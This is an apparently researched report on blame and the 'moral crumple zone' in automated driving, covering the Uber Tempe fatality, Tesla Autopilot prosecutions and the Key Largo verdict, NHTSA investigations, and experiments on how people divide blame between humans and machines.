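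A more basic problem with comparing Vasquez to an ordinary driver is that people perform much worse when they supervise a self-driving car than when they drive one. Visual Expert, a specialist's website, criticises the police for ignoring this. The police also tested visibility from a car moving at 5 mph, with an officer who knew to look for a pedestrian. These objections make the exact margin uncertain, but Vasquez was not watching the road. An attentive person in her seat could probably have stopped in time, and could almost certainly have at least slowed the car before it hit Herzberg.

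### The safety driver's job

Uber required its operators to monitor the road and the software, keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, and log unusual events on a tablet. They could drive for up to ten hours, with a break at least every four and a half. Vasquez had been driving for only about 45 minutes before the crash, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Familiarity is a more likely explanation for her inattention, because she had already completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

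Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two employees, one to watch the road and another in the passenger seat to log events on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet, which made logging simpler, and gave both tasks to one person. This let it put more test cars on the road. Vasquez switched to training for the solo job on 25 October 2017, less than five months before the crash. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB's view was that a second employee could also spot hazards and reminded the driver to do the job. Presumably, a colleague in the next seat would also discourage the driver from watching television.

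Uber banned phones in its test cars and had a camera pointing at each driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. The company therefore knew that operators were using their phones and could have found out how many. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. She had never been reprimanded, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. According to True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*, Lauren Smiley's feature about Vasquez, on her way out of Uber's garage that night she drove past a poster that showed a driver staring at a phone, with the slogan "It Can Wait".

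The evidence that she was watching a video is strong, though indirect. Hulu's records showed that her account was playing the talent show *The Voice* for about 42 minutes before the crash (Fortune, 2018). In video from inside the car, she sometimes appeared to smirk or laugh while looking down. She told the NTSB that she had been using the tablet, but it had recorded no input from her since she switched the automation back on about 19 minutes before the crash.

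The camera recorded the safety driver's eyes but not her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. She was looking at that spot for 34 percent of the time that the car was moving on public roads, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road where Herzberg died.

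### The NTSB's probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her personal phone had visually distracted her throughout the trip. It listed these contributing factors, in this order:

1. Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks;
2. Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators;
3. Uber's lack of adequate mechanisms for dealing with automation complacency;
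4. Herzberg's crossing the road outside a crosswalk while impaired;
5. the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

The NTSB attributed all three of Uber's failures to its "inadequate safety culture". The self-driving unit employed more than a thousand people but had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, but had no experience in safety management. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers, so it clearly expected people to cross the road where they should not. Yet it did not prepare its software for this, although its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

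Herzberg had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which may have affected her judgement, and Arizona law required her to give way to traffic. Signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, but the median she was crossing from had decorative brickwork that looked like a path. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

Arizona required almost nothing of companies that tested self-driving cars with a person inside. They did not have to apply for permission or explain how they would keep their drivers attentive. The governor suspended Uber's testing in the state eight days after the crash, but by November 2019 Arizona had not changed its requirements.

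The NTSB's findings are consistent with each other, although Visual Expert argues that the board contradicted itself by explaining at length why people supervise automation badly and then blaming the crash on a person who had done so. The criticism has some merit, because the NTSB called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and an employer should plan for typical effects. Board member Bruce Landsberg called the crash "predictable and avoidable". But misconduct isn't innocent just because an employer had good reason to expect it. A shop that never counts its tills should expect some theft, and the thief is still responsible for it. The NTSB did, however, make the other failures easy to overlook by listing the last one first, as the "probable cause".

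### Who was punished

At first, Herzberg got most of the blame. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that Uber was probably not at fault and that any driver would have struggled to avoid someone who came out of the shadows. She had seen the car's video, in which Herzberg appears only about two seconds before the impact. The NTSB later found the video misleading. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see it considerably better than the recording suggests, and the streetlights would have lit Herzberg's path.

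The Hulu records turned attention to Vasquez. In June 2018 the police concluded that the crash would not have happened if she had been monitoring the road, according to the Los Angeles Times. She had already lost her job by then because Uber closed its Tempe operation in May.

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the *Arizona State Law Journal*'s *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. The company never faced a criminal trial. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of Yavapai County, decided there was no basis for holding it criminally liable. She had taken the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. Her decision came eight months before the NTSB published its findings about how Uber managed safety.

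Vasquez's own case went back to Maricopa County. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* dates her negligent homicide charge to 15 September 2020. A conviction would have carried at least a year in prison, according to the television station KTNV. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The offence was an "undesignated felony", so the court could reclassify it as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. The full term would have run until July 2026.

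The NTSB's findings would support a criminal case against Uber much like the French one against Air France and Airbus, but no American court heard such a case. The settlement cost Uber money, but Vasquez was the only one to get a criminal record.

### Whether Vasquez was a moral crumple zone

Vasquez had more control, by the working test, than the pilots of Flight 447 or the operators at Three Mile Island. She could have got the information she needed by looking through the windscreen. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. She had the authority to act, since touching the brake or turning the wheel would have switched off the automation at once. She also had the skill, since braking for a pedestrian is ordinary driving and she had completed at least three weeks of training.

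*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. The question does not quite fit her case, because Uber had told her to watch the road continuously and she stopped watching well before the emergency. It would fit if her job had been to relax until the car alerted her.

The safety driver had almost no control over the conditions of the job. Uber decided to have her work alone, switch off Volvo's braking, omit a warning at the start of the one-second pause and leave the camera footage unwatched. A different decision on any of these could have given Herzberg a better chance, and Uber was able to reverse all of them after the crash.

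The most difficult question is whether Vasquez was responsible for her own inattention. The dullness that Sterz and colleagues describe would excuse a supervisor whose mind wandered while watching the road, but it is a weaker excuse for someone who put on a television programme at about the time she set out. Kroll and colleagues advise investigators to assume, in general, that operators act in good faith and make the best judgements they can, but the video makes it hard to assume this of Vasquez. They also point out that an accident may have no single root cause, which fits Tempe well.

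Vasquez was only partly a moral crumple zone. She deserved some of the blame, but others deserved a larger share than they got. A more conscientious driver might well have saved Herzberg that night, unlike in cases where replacing the operator would have changed nothing. But Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe, and it had caught others using their phones even though it rarely checked. Its software did not expect jaywalkers, and a distracted driver was likely to encounter one eventually, a risk that prosecuting one driver did nothing to reduce.

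### What Uber changed, and later robotaxi tests

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put a second employee back in each car. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and set up a safety department independent of the people developing the software.

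The technical changes dealt with each of the failures in the last six seconds. The software now kept an object's previous positions when its classification changed, and it allowed for jaywalkers. Uber removed the one-second pause and let the software brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It also changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's braking system could stay on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. The NTSB thought these changes reduced the risk, but it wanted Uber to finish building a full safety management system, which the company expected to take until 2024. In 2020 Uber announced that it was selling the unit to the start-up Aurora for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

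Some later tests have given the human much less to do. When Tesla began carrying passengers in robotaxis in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put an employee called a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. A monitor there can tell the car to stop but cannot easily steer it, so they have less control than Vasquez had. In January 2026 Tesla began offering some rides in Austin without a monitor. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, already ran a service in several cities with nobody at the wheel.

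Traffic laws have also begun to assign responsibility to someone other than the person in the car. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law while the system is engaged. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself. Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes to the road safety regulator, but those reports do not determine fault. The state rules also do not determine who must pay for an injury, or whether prosecutors could charge a monitor who failed to press the button.

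## Tesla drivers and Autopilot in American courts

Uber paid and trained Rafaela Vasquez to supervise its test car. Tesla owners do a similar job when they use Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, but they are unpaid and their only instructions come with the car. In 2019, two drivers using Autopilot ran through intersections in Gardena, California, and Key Largo, Florida, and killed people. Prosecutors charged the Gardena driver with manslaughter and did not charge Tesla. In the Florida case, a jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver but ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. Tesla has appealed.

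### What Autopilot does and what Tesla promised

Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The Society of Automotive Engineers classes it as a "Level 2" system, meaning that it assists with speed and steering while the driver stays responsible for both. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the agreed facts of the Florida case. It notes that, under the engineers' guidance, someone using a Level 2 system has to control the speed and steering "just as if the system is not engaged". A driver who followed this guidance literally would get very little benefit from Autopilot.

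Each time a driver switched on Autosteer, a message on the Tesla's screen reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, "with a fully attentive driver". But Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere, including on two-lane country roads.

Tesla's marketing gave a different impression. In one commercial, Tesla claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. Tesla was more or less using the driver's nominal responsibility as a selling point. It had staged parts of the commercial, and one of its cars crashed during filming. In a 2017 TED talk, chief executive Elon Musk predicted that owners would be able to sleep in their moving cars in about two years.

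The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that drivers are not in control. The criticism appears in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which summarises the agency's main investigation of Autopilot. Other carmakers generally chose words such as "assist" or "team" for their systems' names.

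### What the regulator found

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes in which Teslas using it hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scene of an earlier accident. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analysed sixteen such crashes. In those with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds. In the eleven with more detailed data, no driver braked or swerved between five and two seconds before impact.

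All eleven drivers had their hands on the wheel, which was how Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention. Most of them had therefore passed the check without paying attention. Nine of the eleven received no alert until the last minute before the crash, and four received none at all.

The most widely noticed finding was that, on average, Autopilot "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact". Some people suspected that Tesla had designed the system to switch off so that the company could later deny that Autopilot was on. Futurism, for example, wrote that the finding cast doubt on crash reports that seemed to clear the system. NHTSA did not say why Autopilot had switched off or accuse Tesla of hiding anything. A collision warning went off just before impact in most of the sixteen crashes, and the emergency brakes came on in about half, so the shutdown may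 simply have been part of the car's response to an obstacle it had detected too late.

Switching Autopilot off just before impact would also be a poor way to hide a crash from the regulator, because since June 2021 carmakers have had to report crashes if the driver-assistance system was active in the 30 seconds before impact (The Drive, *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems*). The figure of under a second is an average across sixteen crashes, so Autopilot may have shut off earlier in some of them, though the article treats it as true of each one. Still, a driver who had stopped watching could not have used a handoff that late.

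NHTSA had reviewed 956 reported crashes by the time it closed the investigation in April 2024. For 109 of the crashes in which a Tesla hit something in its path, it could work out how long the hazard had been visible. An attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact in 59 of them, and at least ten seconds before in 19. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak check on drivers' attention with a system that they could use almost anywhere.

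The design could also discourage drivers from helping to steer. On the competing systems that NHTSA tested, a driver could adjust the steering and the lane-keeping would then resume by itself. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off. In 55 of the crashes that NHTSA studied closely, the driver seemed to have switched Autosteer off this way without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. Most of those cars crashed within five seconds. Like the pilots of Flight 447, these drivers may not have known which parts of the automation were still working.

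All these figures come from crashes, so they cannot show how often drivers on Autopilot looked up in time. They do show that inattention was common enough for Tesla to expect it. In an earlier crash investigated by the NTSB, the driver could not remember whether he had been holding a coffee mug or a bagel. Whether Tesla could expect inattention matters legally because, in NHTSA's view, a driver's misuse does not rule out a defect in the car, particularly if the misuse was foreseeable.

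### The prosecution of Kevin Aziz Riad

On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad, who worked for a limousine service, left a freeway in his Tesla Model S at 74 mph with Autopilot on. The car ran a red light in Gardena and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. A Tesla engineer testified that nobody had applied the brakes, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*.

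Los Angeles County prosecutors filed two counts of vehicular manslaughter in October 2021. According to Krisher and Dazio (2022), Riad seemed to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge for a fatal crash while using a partially automated driving system. (Prosecutors had charged Vasquez a year earlier, but she was testing a car that was meant to drive itself.)

Riad at first pleaded not guilty, but in 2023 he pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. He had faced more than seven years in prison, but that June a judge sentenced him to two years of probation, 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service. He could go to prison for four years if he broke the terms of his probation, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla driver sentenced to probation for deadly Autopilot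 crash*. Fortune (2023) later reported that he also had to pay $23,000 in restitution.

Alcazar Lopez's wife blamed both Riad and Tesla, and thought probation was too lenient. In The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023), experts interpreted the charges as a warning to drivers that they could not rely on systems like Autopilot. The warning was fair, since Riad could have braked at any time and stopping at a red light is ordinary driving. But it was aimed only at drivers, and the case did not address whether Tesla should have let anyone use Autopilot on a city street.

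### The crash in Key Largo

George McGee bought his 2019 Model S partly to help with a 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo. On 25 April 2019, he was driving with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a rural two-lane road a few miles from his home. The cruise control limited the car to 45 mph away from highways, so he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while Autosteer kept steering. About a minute before the crash, an on-screen alert warned that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

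McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-intersection with a stop sign, and a Chevrolet Tahoe was parked on the far side. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but no alarm sounded and the emergency brakes did not come on. Autopilot switched off about 1.65 seconds before impact, with a visual alert and no recorded cause. The Tesla hit the Tahoe and pushed it into Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was severely injured.

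"I dropped my phone and looked down and I ran the stop sign," McGee told the police. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about eleven seconds at 62 mph. By the working test, he had effective control because he only needed to look up and brake.

Tesla also had good reason to know that McGee was not paying attention. If a driver ignored too many warnings, Autopilot locked them out for the rest of the drive, a penalty known as a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often got round them by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

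### How the award adds up to $243 million

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla for defective design and inadequate warnings. McGee had already settled with them, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, as Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports, although similar cases had ended in settlements or dismissals.

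In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It valued the harm at $129 million, including $70 million for Angulo's injuries. Tesla owes only its 33% share of that amount, plus punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss.

| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total compensatory damages | $129 million |
| McGee's 67% share, which Tesla does not owe | $86.43 million |
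| Tesla's 33% share | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total that Tesla owes | $242.57 million |

### The appeal

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of all three states support Tesla. No ruling had been reported when Curley (2026) covered Tesla's latest filing on 9 November.

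In its motion to Judge Bloom, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. Florida law judges a design by the technology available when the product was made. The plaintiffs' experts said the car should have had three more features: "geofencing" to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla replied that the experts could not name a 2019 car with all three, and that no car would have stopped for a driver with his foot on the accelerator. Tesla also argued that evidence about Musk's predictions, other crashes and its handling of the car's data had prejudiced the jury.

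*Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that the jury heard enough to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash.

McGee's testimony only partly supports the claim that he was misled. He knew the car could not drive itself and that stopping at signs was his job. There is no evidence that he saw the commercial, and he did not think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase. Yet he believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle while on Autopilot. He could easily have held both beliefs, because people who know they are supposed to supervise a machine still come to trust it.

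The case for a defect is stronger. Tesla may be right that no 2019 car had all three features, but it did not need new technology to make a strikeout continue after a roadside stop. Geofencing was also realistic. The car already limited its cruise control to 45 mph away from highways, so its software could tell one kind of road from another. General Motors had been selling a Cadillac with both geofencing and a driver-facing camera since 2017.

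The plaintiffs' case is weakest on causation. Their own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. A person who has to steer is probably less likely to bend down to search the floor, but nobody can prove what McGee would have done if he had been steering.

The punitive damages could be reduced even if the rest of the verdict stands. Florida generally limits them to three times the compensatory damages, but the two sides disagree about which figure to multiply. Judge Bloom used the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. Tesla and its supporters use only Tesla's $42.57 million share, which would limit the punitive damages to $127.7 million and reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million.

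Tesla has a useful precedent for avoiding punitive damages entirely. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court barred them in a lawsuit over another death on Autopilot in 2019 (Capriel, 2025, *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). The court called the features "state-of-the-art" and noted Tesla's repeated warnings against misuse. Federal courts applying Florida law normally follow such decisions.

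Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) gives a less convincing reason, that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Punitive damages depend on how badly a defendant behaved, and a company can behave very badly while causing a third of the harm. Whether Tesla behaved badly enough is a separate question, and Florida sets a high standard, requiring clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

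### Whether the verdict discourages safer cars

In the appeal, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with three other trade associations, calls the verdict an "innovation tax". The plaintiffs claimed that this car needed geofencing, a driver camera and braking for obstacles outside the lane because it had Autopilot, not that every car needs them. Tesla might therefore have avoided the lawsuit by offering no driver assistance, and the Chamber fears that other manufacturers will respond to the verdict by holding back features that would save lives. *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports that an association of manufacturers has also objected that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving.

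An association of plaintiffs' lawyers, by contrast, told the court that liability encourages innovation by giving companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

The Chamber is right that the verdict treats a car with Autopilot more strictly than one without it, but this is reasonable because Autopilot changes what drivers do and so may need safeguards that an ordinary car does not. The Chamber also assumes that driver-assistance features save lives overall. That may be true in general, but NHTSA found that gaps in Tesla's data left Autopilot's crash rate uncertain. The automatic crash reports Tesla receives mostly cover crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes reported to police.

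The Chamber would rather leave design choices to engineers and safety regulators than to juries. The regulator did get Tesla to change Autopilot, but more than four years after Benavides died.

### Shared fault and the moral crumple zone

McGee does not fit Elish's definition well, because his control was not limited. He admitted he was careless, and the jury gave him most of the blame. The idea is still relevant to his case, because a careless driver may protect a manufacturer better than an innocent one. The driver deserves some of the blame, so there seems to be no need to look further. Tesla argued that McGee's recklessness explained everything, and if the jury had agreed, he would have taken Tesla's share of the blame as well as his own.

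So it is better to ask how much of the blame a person should bear than whether that person is a moral crumple zone. The Florida jury could answer this because it had to divide the fault. A criminal court doesn't divide fault. Prosecutors could not charge Riad with part of a manslaughter, and a driver can be guilty of gross negligence whether or not the manufacturer was also at fault. The two cases therefore ended differently partly because one was civil and the other criminal. The outcomes don't show that Riad had more control than McGee, or that Tesla did less wrong in California.

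The jury's 33% is a rough judgment. No formula exists for comparing a few seconds of inattention with years of design decisions, and another jury might have chosen 10% or 50%. But dividing fault even roughly makes the manufacturer explain its choices in court, which may never happen in a case against the driver alone.

### What Tesla has changed

In December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, covering every model with any version of Autopilot. Tesla acknowledged in the recall filing that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances for a system that needs constant supervision. The fix was a software update with more prominent alerts and stricter checks on drivers. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update was adequate, because some updated cars had crashed. Part of the update was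 optional, and drivers could easily undo it.

The recall resulted from NHTSA's investigation and came more than a year and a half before the Florida verdict. A different regulator, the California Department of Motor Vehicles, prompted the change of name. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" was misleading, and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state. By February 2026 Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing.

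Tesla had also stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada in January. It had a commercial reason, since new buyers who want automatic steering now have to pay for Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Despite its name, that system still requires the driver to watch the road. Tesla is also fighting a class action by buyers who accuse it of making deceptive promises about "self-driving" cars, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

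## Experiments on whom people blame when a human and a machine share control

The jury in the Key Largo case put two-thirds of the fault on the driver. One verdict cannot show whether people are generally harder on humans than on machines, because the driver and the car did different things wrong. Researchers can test this in experiments by keeping the crash the same and changing only who was in control. Their results partly support Elish. People tend to blame the human more when the human and the machine both fail, although the gap was very small in a nationally representative sample. When only the machine fails, they mostly blame the machine.

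The idea of a moral crumple zone combines three claims that need separate evidence: that people blame humans more than machines, that they blame humans for things beyond their control, and that developers escape blame as a result.

### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran five studies in which American participants read about cars that had killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver, who monitored the first and was supposed to correct any mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. A machine monitored by a human resembles Tesla's Autopilot, while the reverse resembles Toyota's Guardian, which can take over in an emergency.

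The researchers also varied who made the mistake. In one version, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. In the other, the main driver stayed on a course that would kill the pedestrian and the second driver did not intervene. Participants rated each driver's blame on a 100-point scale and, in the first three studies, how much each had caused the death.

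When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver. In the first study, making the mistake added about 64 points to a driver's rating. Being human added 2 points, which was not reliable after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. A human who does the right thing and is then overridden by a machine therefore seems unlikely to be blamed, at least in a survey.

When both drivers failed, participants blamed the human more, but the size of the gap varied a lot:

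| Study | Participants who read about the relevant cars | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 online workers | Short description of a clear mistake | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 online workers | Short description of a clear mistake | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 online workers | Choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 online workers | Mock news article about a clear mistake | 10.7 |
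| 5 | 2,000 people matched to the US population | Same kind of mock news article | 2.6 |

The researchers think the gap exists because people blame a machine less when a human shares control. In the first study, a machine paired with another machine scored 68 points, while one with a human monitor scored 57. In the second, a fully automated car scored about 76, and a machine with a human monitor about 60. The machine behaved identically each time. Adding a human who also failed protected the machine from some of the blame, much as Elish describes.

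The difference between the last two studies is a reason to be cautious about the others. Both had the same design, but the gap in blame was four times as large among online workers as in the representative sample, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. People who take paid surveys may react differently. The direction of the result was more consistent than its size, since 33 of the 40 demographic groups in the last study blamed the human more. But a gap of 2.6 points out of 100 is too small to explain the headlines after Three Mile Island.

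Participants did not consistently distinguish between the main driver and the monitor. People are bad at monitoring reliable machines, so even equal blame might be unfair to a human monitor. But the stories did not mention this difficulty, and they implied that either driver could have saved the pedestrian. The results therefore cannot show whether people blame humans for things beyond their control.

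### When the driver had little chance to react

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) tested this more directly. The researchers recruited 250 licensed drivers online and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. The median age was 25, and most had rarely or never driven a partially automated car. All of them read about a driver called Robyn, whose car had driven itself successfully for a long time before reaching a situation it could not handle. The car alerted Robyn to take over immediately, but Robyn did not, and the car crashed.

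About fifty people read each of the five versions of the story. Depending on the version, Robyn was watching the road, looking for a podcast, thinking about dinner, reading the news or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated how aware Robyn was and whether Robyn could have taken control successfully. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and its manufacturer were, all on 100-point scales.

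Participants understood that distraction made it harder to take over. The published regression implies that they rated the attentive driver's ability at about 75 on average and the distracted drivers' at about 41. But these ratings had almost no effect on blame. A drop of that size would lower the driver's responsibility by only about 2 points, or by 8 at the edge of the researchers' 99% confidence interval. Distracted drivers got more blame than the attentive one. The researchers estimated that participants held the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. Neither got more of the responsibility when the driver was less able to act.

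The study's title claims more than this evidence supports. Participants thought the attentive driver could probably have taken control, so they were consistent in blaming that driver. The distracted drivers were less able to act, but they had stopped watching the road. We blame a drunk driver for a crash he was too drunk to avoid, because he chose to drink and drive. Participants may have reasoned similarly about Robyn. Some wrote that the driver had chosen to use the car and should have known from the manual what it required.

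The daydreaming versions are a better test because people do not usually decide to let their minds wander. Participants blamed these drivers about as much as the ones who had chosen to read or look for a podcast, which suggests that people blame drivers for lapses they can hardly help. But participants gave similar reasons in both cases, so Beckers and colleagues are unsure whether participants took the difference into account. The few who mentioned that people are easily distracted and slow to react held the driver less responsible. The researchers did not tell participants how automation affects attention, so we don't know whether an expert witness who explained it would change many minds.

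Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, found that people hold the occupants of fully automated cars responsible for accidents, even though the occupants have nothing to supervise. Participants expected occupants to foresee what might happen if they used such a car, and did not overestimate how much control the occupants had. The blame depends on the earlier choice to use the car rather than on control over the crash. The same reasoning would be much harder to apply to a nurse or loan officer whose employer had chosen the software.

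### Experiments in which people blame the machine more

Other researchers have found the opposite bias. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes experiments that Peng Liu of Tianjin University led and published with Du in 2022. Participants judged hypothetical crashes of partially automated cars. The researchers varied whether the automation or the human had caused the crash, and whether the victim was injured or killed.

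Participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more for a crash the automation caused than they blamed the human for a crash the human caused. They also judged the automation's crash more severe and less acceptable, and thought the victim deserved more compensation, even when the injuries were the same. Liu calls this "blame attribution asymmetry" and suggests that crashes caused by automation provoke stronger negative emotions. He worries that the public will overreact to such crashes, whereas Awad and colleagues worry that it will underreact.

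Both could be right, because they made different comparisons. Liu compared a crash caused only by a machine with one caused only by a human. The gap that worries Awad and colleagues appeared when the human and the machine had both failed in the same crash. Someone can consistently think that a machine's mistake is worse than a human's and that a human whose job was to catch the machine's mistake deserves more blame for missing it.

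A further experiment supports this explanation. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, gave 198 participants six stories about a mistake by a lone driver, who was either a human or a machine. Participants blamed the machine more, but the difference was small and accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in scores. They blamed both kinds of driver less when the situation was complex. Awad also worked on the earlier studies, so the opposite results do not come simply from rival groups of researchers.

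The difference in design does not fully explain why the results differ. When only one driver made a mistake in the earlier studies, blame hardly depended on whether that driver was human or machine, although Liu's results would lead us to expect more blame for the machine. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* also contrasts Liu's result with a study in which participants held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident. Liu's explanation is uncertain too, because in *Blame games*, an experiment with 250 participants, human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether minor or severe.

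If more people ride in partially automated cars, familiarity may also reduce the extra blame they place on machines. In an earlier field experiment by Liu and his colleagues, 300 people rode in such a car and afterwards trusted these cars more and had fewer negative feelings about them.

### When the AI only gives advice

Most people who approve AI recommendations at work are more like the human driver in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, who had an AI assistant, than like someone monitoring a machine that acts by itself. When the car crashed with the assistant inactive, participants held the driver more responsible than the assistant by 3.5 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual ratings vary). When the assistant was active, the gap after a crash was still large, at 1.2 standard deviations. But when the assistant was active and the car did not crash, participants held the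 two about equally responsible.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, studied how people assign responsibility for bail decisions. They used real cases from Broward County, Florida, and the defendants' risk scores for reoffending or failing to appear in court, which came from a program called COMPAS. In the first experiment, 200 Americans each read eight cases in which a judge decided whether to grant bail. The judge always followed advice, which came from an AI program in half the cases and from another human judge in the rest. Participants learned whether the defendant had reoffended within two years, then rated the adviser on a seven-point scale for eight kinds of responsibility, including blame, legal liability and the duty to justify the advice. In the second experiment, with 194 participants, the AI or a human judge made the decision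 alone.

In both experiments, participants blamed AI programs and humans to a similar degree, and rated them similarly for liability and for causing the outcome. However, they thought humans had more authority, more of the necessary skills and a stronger obligation to do the job well, although some of these differences were only about 0.2 points.

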